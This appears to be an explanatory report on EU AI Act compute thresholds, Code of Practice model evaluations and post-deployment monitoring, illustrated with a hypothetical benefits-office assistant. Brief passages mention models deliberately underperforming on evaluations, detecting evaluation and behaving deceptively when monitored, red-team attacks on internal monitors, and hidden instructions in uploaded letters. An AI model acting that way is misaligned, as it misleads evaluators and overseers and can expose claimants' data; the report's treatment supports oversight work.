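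The two estimates differ by about 8%. The guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, so either estimate is acceptable. The margin matters more near the threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. The provider does not have to notify based on that estimate, but it has to keep monitoring its compute.

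Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. Monitoring software may report that the chips were busy 95% of the time, even though they achieved only 40% of their peak speed. Entering 95% instead of 40% would raise the estimate to 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The peak also depends on numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count operations the same way at any precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit but enters the chip's 16-bit peak could report half the true compute.

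### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain many groups of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose the developer's model has 400 billion parameters in total but uses only 40 billion for each token. The guidelines state the 6 × P × D formula only for dense models and define P as the total number of parameters. Applied to the sparse model, the formula would again give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times too high.

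The guidelines' more general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A sparse model that uses 40 billion parameters per token does about 6 × 40 billion operations per token, so training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware method gives the same answer and needs no adjustment for sparsity, because it uses the actual training time. The same 16,000 chips at the same utilisation would finish in about six and a half days.

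The sparse model is therefore below the threshold by a factor of almost three, and its provider need not notify the Commission. It has about the same training compute as a dense model with 40 billion parameters and the same training data, so a regulator that looked only at compute would treat the two alike, although the sparse model will usually be more capable.

### What to include in the total

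For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
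| Training any existing weights that the developer built into the model | Failed experiments that taught only the researchers something |
| | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers |

Counting discarded samples can determine whether a provider passes the notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a provider has used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training. It then uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate a trillion tokens of training data, and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP and brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵. If the provider counted only the samples it kept, its total would be about 9.6 × 10²⁴ and it would not notify.

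### Modified models

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is whether the modification uses one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For the dense model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier would reach it by training all 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion more tokens, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

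If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one that does not. For example, training the dense model on another 2 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only 13% of the original compute, so a company that knows the original figure does not become a provider. A company that cannot determine or estimate that figure does, because it has passed the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Original providers could prevent this by publishing their training compute.

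The rule also seems to leave a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company modifies it using a further 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training. That is below the one-third indicator, so on that indicator alone neither company would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third rule is not absolute.

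According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and new data. However, if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of risk duties and must notify the Commission.

### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers may choose to sign, has a transparency chapter with a form for recording this information. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) describes the form as a simple way for signatories to compile what the Act requires. The form begins with the provider's legal name, the model's exact identifier and its public versions, and evidence that the model is authentic, according to Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*.

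The form separates what authorities may see from what goes to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on the model. The table sets out the Act's documentation duties, mostly as the European Commission summarises them. The form is designed to meet these duties.

| Subject | For the AI Office and national authorities | For downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Yes | Yes |
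| Modalities (text, images, audio and so on) | Yes | Types and formats of input and output |
| Data | Training, testing and validation data | Type, origin and selection of the data |
| Training process | Yes | Not listed |
| Compute and energy | Yes | Not listed |
| Use | Intended tasks | Intended tasks, acceptable use and integration instructions |

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* states that the AI Office and national authorities receive the information meant for them only on request. The AI Office has to give the legal basis and purpose of a request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Downstream providers should receive the information meant for them without having to ask.

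If the benefits office is in the EU and builds its own assistant on the dense model, it is a downstream provider and should learn the model's architecture, its input formats and where its training data came from. It might not learn the training compute, which it would need to apply the one-third rule if it retrained the model. A claimant or journalist would get none of this from the form. Providers have to publish only one document on the list, the separate summary of training content.

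Providers of free, open-source models need not prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, so the 10²⁵ threshold is especially important for them. If the developer released both of its 400-billion-parameter models under an open-source licence, it would have to document the dense one in full but could skip the documentation for the sparse one. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content for both.

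NIST's counterpart is a zero draft of a proposed standard for documenting AI models and datasets. A standard based on it would be voluntary, and a developer could follow it without showing the record to any authority. A buyer would have to ask for the record in its contract. The EU form is also voluntary, but a provider that does not use it still has to document its model and give the information to the same recipients. The form describes one general-purpose model and covers data as part of that model's history, whereas the NIST draft treats datasets as subjects in their own right, which would also help someone who wanted to train a different model on the same data. A developer that sells in both markets could probably keep one detailed record and produce both documents from it.

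### How well compute tracks capability

Training compute is an input, and the law is concerned with what the resulting model can do. Three developments have weakened the link.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent. Suppose a company has the dense model write 2 trillion tokens and trains a 40-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and generating the private data takes 1.6 × 10²⁴, for a total of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company does not count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into training the parent, without which the student would be much weaker.

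One argument for this exclusion is that if a student model's total included its parent's compute, a model small enough to run on a phone could be presumed to be among the most advanced. The guidelines may also close part of the gap the exclusion leaves, since they treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle and name distillation as a technique that makes the boundaries between models less clear. A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model might therefore have to cover the student in its risk assessment, but the gap is wider when the student belongs to another company.

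Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. Models could then exceed the capability level that worried lawmakers in 2023 while using less than a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Compute spent when people use a model does not count towards the threshold. AISI cites gains from elicitation equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If longer reasoning and repeated attempts produced the same gains, the sparse model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

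The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to thresholds based on a single quantity, which it considers a significant departure from the technology-neutral rules the AI Act began with. The sparse and dense models illustrate the objection, because two designs with similar abilities could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### The Commission's reasons and the 2026 review

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. It argues that nobody could write a complete list of the tasks that make a model general. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission is still looking for other criteria that small companies could apply, and may consider benchmarks in future.

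The best argument for using training compute is probably that it can be known earlier than benchmark scores. A developer can calculate from its plans that training a model will take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, months before anyone could run a benchmark on it. Benchmark scores also depend on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities, so a provider could stay below a score threshold by testing its model badly.

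The Act also has remedies for both kinds of error, though they are not equally strong. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, and can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission must itself identify and designate capable models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Distilled and sparse models are therefore more likely to be missed than large, inefficient ones.

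By 2026 the main complaint was about the level of the threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers build larger ones. For example, if the compute used in frontier training runs grew fourfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023 would have to reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ by 2026. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because developers can then train equally dangerous models with less compute. A model that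 could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after more advanced models are released.

The Act's wording supports raising the threshold, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will change over time. But a higher threshold would release some providers from duties even though their models were no less capable. The Commission could reduce this problem by designating more models individually, which would require clear criteria and staff to apply them.

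In an internal note, the European Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Erben and colleagues had suggested reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with advice from expert groups, which would at least make changes easier for developers to anticipate.

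The Commission can revise the 10²³ and one-third figures by amending its guidelines, but it needs a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the 10²⁵ threshold. The Act requires it to adjust that threshold when technological developments make this necessary. Until it does, the developer of the dense model has to notify the Commission even if its model is well behind the frontier, and then argue for an exemption.

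## Model evaluation under the European Union's Code of Practice

Unless the developer of the dense model wins an exemption, it must also evaluate the model for systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes this duty but leaves the method largely open. Independent experts supplied a method in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dated 10 July 2025. The chapter sets out ten commitments, with the detail on evaluation in Appendix 3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

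### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act either way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

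The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, so a signatory could follow every measure and still be in breach of the Act. UGGC Avocats' law firm article *AI Act* overstates the benefit of signing when it describes a "presumption of compliance". Signing does seem to bring practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

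The table shows where the main developers stood in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| On the Commission's list of signatories | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, among others |

The list was slightly longer at first, with about 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). It does not show how many companies apply the safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. Several signatories probably have no such model.

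xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It called parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

### Planning the assessment

Suppose the developer of the dense model signs. Its main deadlines are:

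| When | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Approve a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk |
| Within five business days of approving it | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework |
| During training | Run lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, including the evaluations in Appendix 3 |
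| By release | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Update the Model Report |
| At least every 12 months | Check whether the Framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it |

In the full assessment, each signatory first identifies risks. It has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It also has to look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

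For cyber-attacks, the developer might imagine a criminal group that uses the model to break into hospital networks. It then has to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. Suppose it defines the first tier like this:

> Without safeguards or human help, the model takes control of at least half of the simulated networks in our test.

At least one tier must be above the model's current level. If the model reaches that tier, the developer needs to add a higher one, perhaps at 80% of the networks. The Framework must also describe the protections each tier requires, so the developer has to think about them before it knows the model's score.

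The tests during training can be simple and automated, and need not meet the requirements of Appendix 3. The developer could run a short set of cyber tasks each time training compute passes another 10²⁵ FLOP, and start the full assessment early if the scores jump.

### Validity, reproducibility and elicitation

Evaluations before release must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Suppose the developer builds 60 simulated networks and the model, given one try at each, takes control of 24 (40%).

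**Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. The Code gives examples of how to show it, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of transcripts. The Code sets no minimum sample size. With 60 networks, the 95% margin around the 40% score is about 12 percentage points, so the interval reaches 52% and includes the tier. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 networks.

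For **external validity**, the developer can document how the test differs from the real world. For example, the model may do better against simulated networks that nobody defends than against a hospital whose staff notice the intrusion.

**Reproducibility** means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by, for example, releasing the test material securely to the AI Office, which lets them keep the tasks out of future training data.

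Signatories must also use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Elicitation must at least match what the people in the misuse scenario could achieve, and must give the model at least the tools and software it will have in ordinary use.

One try per network may therefore be too few. A criminal group would not give up after a single failure, so the developer allows five tries. The same model then takes control of 33 of the 60 networks (55%), which is enough to reach the tier.

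The Code does not specify how capable a misuser the developer should assume. However, its provisions on protecting model weights from theft describe attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The developer could use the same description for misusers. If a try costs €200, such a group could afford 5,000 tries at one hospital, so even five tries looks low. The developer could plot the success rate against the number of tries to see whether it levels off.

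### Evaluation teams and their resources

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having developed an evaluation method that is published and peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. An experienced penetration tester without a degree could therefore qualify.

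Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. Four weeks could be enough for the 60 networks, but the sessions alone took eight weeks in the laboratory uplift trial by Hong and colleagues.

Teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software faults or refusals that lower the model's score. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model's internal workings, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is less likely to refuse tasks it can do.

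### Independent external evaluators

The developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to running its own tests, with the same standard of access, time and resources. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model evaluation, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. They must also be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management.

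Under one of two exceptions, a developer may go without external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A call of that length followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, so a month before release is too late to begin the search.

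The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full process, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must have no materially different risk scenario, no known difference likely to increase the risk materially, and no higher scores than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

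A very strict reading of that margin would make the exception almost useless. If two models are equally capable and each benchmark is an independent coin toss, the new one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than the other on every one of ten benchmarks. A loose reading would let more capable models through. The Code also tells developers to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty, which favours a fairly strict reading.

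The exception mostly helps established companies. A newcomer whose model is well behind the frontier usually cannot use a rival's closed model as its reference, because the newcomer lacks the necessary information about that model.

### The decision and the Model Report

Suppose that, because the dense model reached the first cyber tier, the developer's Framework requires stronger protections before release. The developer adds a filter for attack requests and limits the most powerful features to vetted customers. It must then reassess the risk, including when people try to bypass the safeguards. This time, a red team gets the protected model to take control of 3 of the 60 networks (5%).

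The developer decides whether 5% is acceptable. The Code requires a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that stop working, but lets the developer choose its size. The exact 95% confidence interval around the 5% extends to about 14%, so a developer with a 10% limit should hesitate to accept the result, particularly since attackers will have much more time than the red team had.

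If it goes ahead, the developer explains its decision in the Model Report. The report has to include:

- why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports by external evaluators, or the reason there were none.

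Five samples show the AI Office what a test looks like but are too few to check its quality. If 20% of the transcripts contain a refusal that the developer overlooked, five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one. If only 5% do, the chance falls to 23%, and the AI Office, which can ask for more samples, would need 59 for a 95% chance.

The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Meanwhile, the developer must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer must publish only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

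### What triggers a new evaluation

A developer has to reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Suppose that, after release, the developer wants to let the model run programs on users' computers. This changes what the model can do, so the developer has to finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the feature.

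Events outside the developer's control can also trigger an update to its report. For example, its model or a similar one from another company may be involved in a serious incident or near miss, or researchers may publish an elicitation method that raises the model's cyber score from 55% to 75%. The developer then has a "reasonable" time to make the update.

More computing power at the time of use can also be a trigger, so the Code covers a change that the 10²⁵ threshold misses.

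The developer need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still sound. It can also skip a six-monthly update if the model's behaviour and abilities have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified.

### How RAND and the AI Office fill in open terms

The chapter uses "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art" throughout, but signatories have to look elsewhere, including to research, for much of what these terms mean. The Code cites a RAND report on securing model weights as relevant guidance for security measures. For human uplift studies, the suggestions that Paskov and colleagues gathered at RAND would make "internal validity" more concrete. For example, a signatory could commit to keeping one fixed version of the model available until a study ends. RAND has no authority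 over signatories, who may justify another method.

The AI Office's interpretation carries more weight, because the Code directs signatories to read the chapter together with the Office's guidance. The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce intended to make companies apply the Code consistently. Marginal-risk clauses let a developer accept a risk because other companies' models already pose it. In July 2026, the Office took the position that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

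The Office is also working out who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator. The Code sets no limit on the share of income an evaluator can earn from one developer, though a share such as 60% looks like financial dependence. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts suggested clarifying parts of the system, including its criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its response on 21 October and warned that its views may change. Strict scoring would make external evaluations more credible, but if few firms qualify, more developers will be able to use the exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator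 and fail to find one.

A workshop in January 2027 will cover embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings. Embedded evaluators could learn, for example, that a developer tried ten elicitation methods and reported the result from the weakest, which an evaluator with access only to the finished model could easily miss. They may also become friendly with the staff they assess, and the Office suggests rotating evaluators as one possible safeguard.

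Who within a company should be responsible for risk is also unsettled. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules and provides a checklist for dividing up the responsibilities. One way to satisfy the Code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. In the example, someone other than the person who wants to launch the dense model would then check whether 5% is low enough.

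### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist from Oxford (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

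The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

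One set of requests asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Some recipients develop the world's most advanced models, but the Commission has not named them. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links that figure to replies about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so it is safer not to assume that 30 companies had to explain their evaluations.

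The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October and seems not to have issued any fines under these rules by early December. A request does not itself mean that a company broke the law. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, so one without a full evaluation is not necessarily in breach. If a reply is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

### Is the Code too vague to audit?

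An auditor can easily check whether the developer sent its report on time and included five samples, but it is harder to check whether 60 networks were "large enough" or five tries "state of the art". The glossary helps only partly, because it defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, so the companies under review help set the standard. It defines the state of the art as something beyond best practice.

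Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that evaluation requirements need to be clear enough for an evaluator in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret. Two signatories could currently report the same cyber risk using different tiers, numbers of attempts and safety margins, and a regulator would struggle to compare their results.

One argument against fixed requirements is that they would soon be out of date. For example, a rule written in July 2025 that allowed agents one million tokens per task might now guarantee weak elicitation. The Code's drafters expected the AI Office to keep adding guidance as methods changed, according to a statement by the chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

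Signatories must also record key decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods. An auditor can therefore ask why the developer stopped at five tries, and compare its answer with the results at ten. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reporting on elicitation with the Code's Appendix 3, looking at details such as whether they varied the computing power available during a test.

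An auditor can use the Code to check whether a developer followed a process and gave reasons, but would need a good deal of judgement to decide whether the testing was good enough, because the Code is vague on that point. The AI Office could make this clearer by publishing worked examples for each of the four main risks, with the sample sizes, numbers of tries and safety margins it would consider adequate.

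### Is it too burdensome?

The tests themselves seem to require much less compute and money than training. Running the dense model 10,000 times, with 2.5 million tokens per run, would take 2 × 10²² FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. This is less than 0.1% of the training compute. Four teams of ten people working for 20 days would cost €800,000 at €1,000 per person per day. The training run in the earlier hardware example used 23 million chip-hours, which would cost about €46 million at €2 per chip-hour.

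Delay could cost a developer much more, because an eight-week search and evaluation is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. The developer can shorten the wait by choosing evaluators early and testing nearly finished versions, as long as it repeats any test that later changes make unreliable. Templates also save time, such as the example framework based on the Code that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which has a section on standards for model evaluations.

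The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

This reply weakens as more models cross the compute threshold. A newcomer with a model well behind the frontier might have to pay for external evaluations of risks that stronger models already pose, while a larger rival avoids such evaluations by comparing its new model with its own older one. The Commission could address this better by raising the threshold or granting more exemptions than by relaxing Appendix 3, which would also weaken the tests for the most capable models.

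## Guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment

A benefits office can test its AI assistant carefully before release and still miss problems that appear later. The company that supplies the language model may update it, and the office will edit its own documents when the rules change. Claimants will also ask new questions. If a new housing payment starts in April, thousands of people will ask about something that no test question covered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models can also detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in use.

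Tests before release also miss rare failures. Suppose the assistant reveals one claimant's income to another in one session out of every 10,000. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions include at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 300 sessions this is about 3%, so the office would almost certainly release the assistant without seeing the fault. The office would need to test about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If claimants hold 20,000 sessions a month, the failure will happen about twice a month.

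Someone has to review the 30,000 sessions that real use produces in six weeks. At three minutes each, that takes 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. A scanner like those evaluators use on test logs would reduce the work. If it catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions, staff have to read only about 300 sessions, which takes 15 hours. The chance of finding at least one failure falls slightly, to 93%.

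The office can check the 90% figure by planting failures in test sessions, because it would expect only about three real failures, too few for a check. If the scanner catches 45 of 50 planted failures, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 78% to 97%. Developers' monitors need testing too, and in July 2026 AISI published early lessons from a red team's attacks on the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

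The office can check for this particular failure more cheaply with a program that compares the owner of each file the assistant opens with the claimant who is logged in, and flags every mismatch. The program would miss private information that reached the assistant some other way, for example in a letter filed under the wrong name.

### CAISI's report on monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote the report NIST AI 800-4 for CAISI. NIST published it on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology issued report on challenges*. NIST AI 800-4 describes the problems that practitioners and researchers report but does not recommend a method, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it.

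The evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The listed attendance was 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger consortium meeting. That adds up to 216, although the text gives a total of over 250. CAISI drafted a set of categories from the first 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised it after hearing from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, so the quotations are near-verbatim.

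This is reasonable evidence of what people find difficult about monitoring, but it cannot show how often deployed systems fail or which monitoring methods work best. The review also excluded papers released after June 2025, so it contains no research on the frontier models of 2026.

The report distinguishes six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the third column below apply them to the benefits assistant.

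| Kind | What it measures | Example | Some of the problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of answers that advisers mark correct | Few agreed baselines; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Response times and outages | Logs scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether claimants take the right next step | Little research on how people and systems change each other |
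| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions in uploaded letters | Models may behave deceptively when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether staff use it within the provider's terms | Little tracking of breaches; rules differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups stop claiming what they are owed | No settled measures of benefit |

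Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect who attended.

The last row includes harms that an incident log could miss. If the assistant understates the weekly payment due to 10,000 people by €2 each, together they lose about €1 million a year, but perhaps nobody loses enough to complain. To detect the error, the office would have to compare a sample of the assistant's figures with the correct ones.

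Across all six kinds of monitoring, practitioners also lack trusted standards and often do not know what to measure or what to do when they find an anomaly. Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET likewise called logging standards underdeveloped in filings to NIST about AI agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Of the three, only Splunk sells software for analysing logs.

Rao and colleagues do not specify who should monitor, how often, or what should trigger a new evaluation. An organisation can use their six categories to check for omissions, but it has to answer these questions itself.

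### Logs and evidence after an incident

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST IR 8621, published later that year, summarises what they said and what NIST plans to do.

Participants said that an organisation using an AI system may not hold the records it needs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control them. Participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. The benefits office should negotiate these terms before it signs, because a provider has little reason to offer them after an incident.

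Records matter more for AI systems than for most software because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. If an AI assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that asking it ten more times will produce no dangerous answers. The original log may be the only proof that a user received one.

An abstract for the workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists records that organisations should arrange to collect in advance. These records include prompts, a baseline for detecting changes in the model, and patterns of access to embeddings, the numerical form in which many search programs store documents. Organisations also need an inventory of their models, training data and agent tools.

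#### What NIST plans to publish

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk, it is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part A would apply if an attacker used a planted instruction to extract claimants' files, while the office would need Part B if the assistant invented a deadline that caused a claimant to lose a payment.

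Part B may still offer little help with ordinary errors in benefits advice. NIST counted hallucinations as malfunctions in its opening slides, but said this work would focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety".

NIST may also revise SP 800-92, on managing logs, and SP 800-150, on sharing information about threats. It plans separate work on tracing what AI systems do. None of this has a deadline, so organisations that deploy AI now will have to design their own logs.

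A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would define what data to include in AI incident reports, according to NIST slides. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The UK's AISI published technical guidance that month on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

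### A monitoring plan for the benefits assistant

Suppose the office runs the search program and the filters itself, and pays a provider to run the language model. The table shows what the office might want to log, who could see each record, and what would make it evaluate the assistant again.

| Record | Who can see it | What would prompt a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The office; the provider sees what passes through its model | Advisers find more wrong answers than a set limit |
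| Documents returned by the search | The office; the provider sees passages sent to the model | A benefit rule changes, or the search finds the right rule less often |
| Model version | The provider; the office only if told | Any change |
| System prompt and filter settings | The office; the provider sees the prompt | Any change |
| Claimants' files opened | The office | One file opened for the wrong person |
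| Complaints and corrected payments | The office | One serious harm, or several similar complaints |
| Reasoning that the provider withholds | The provider | The provider reports a fault |

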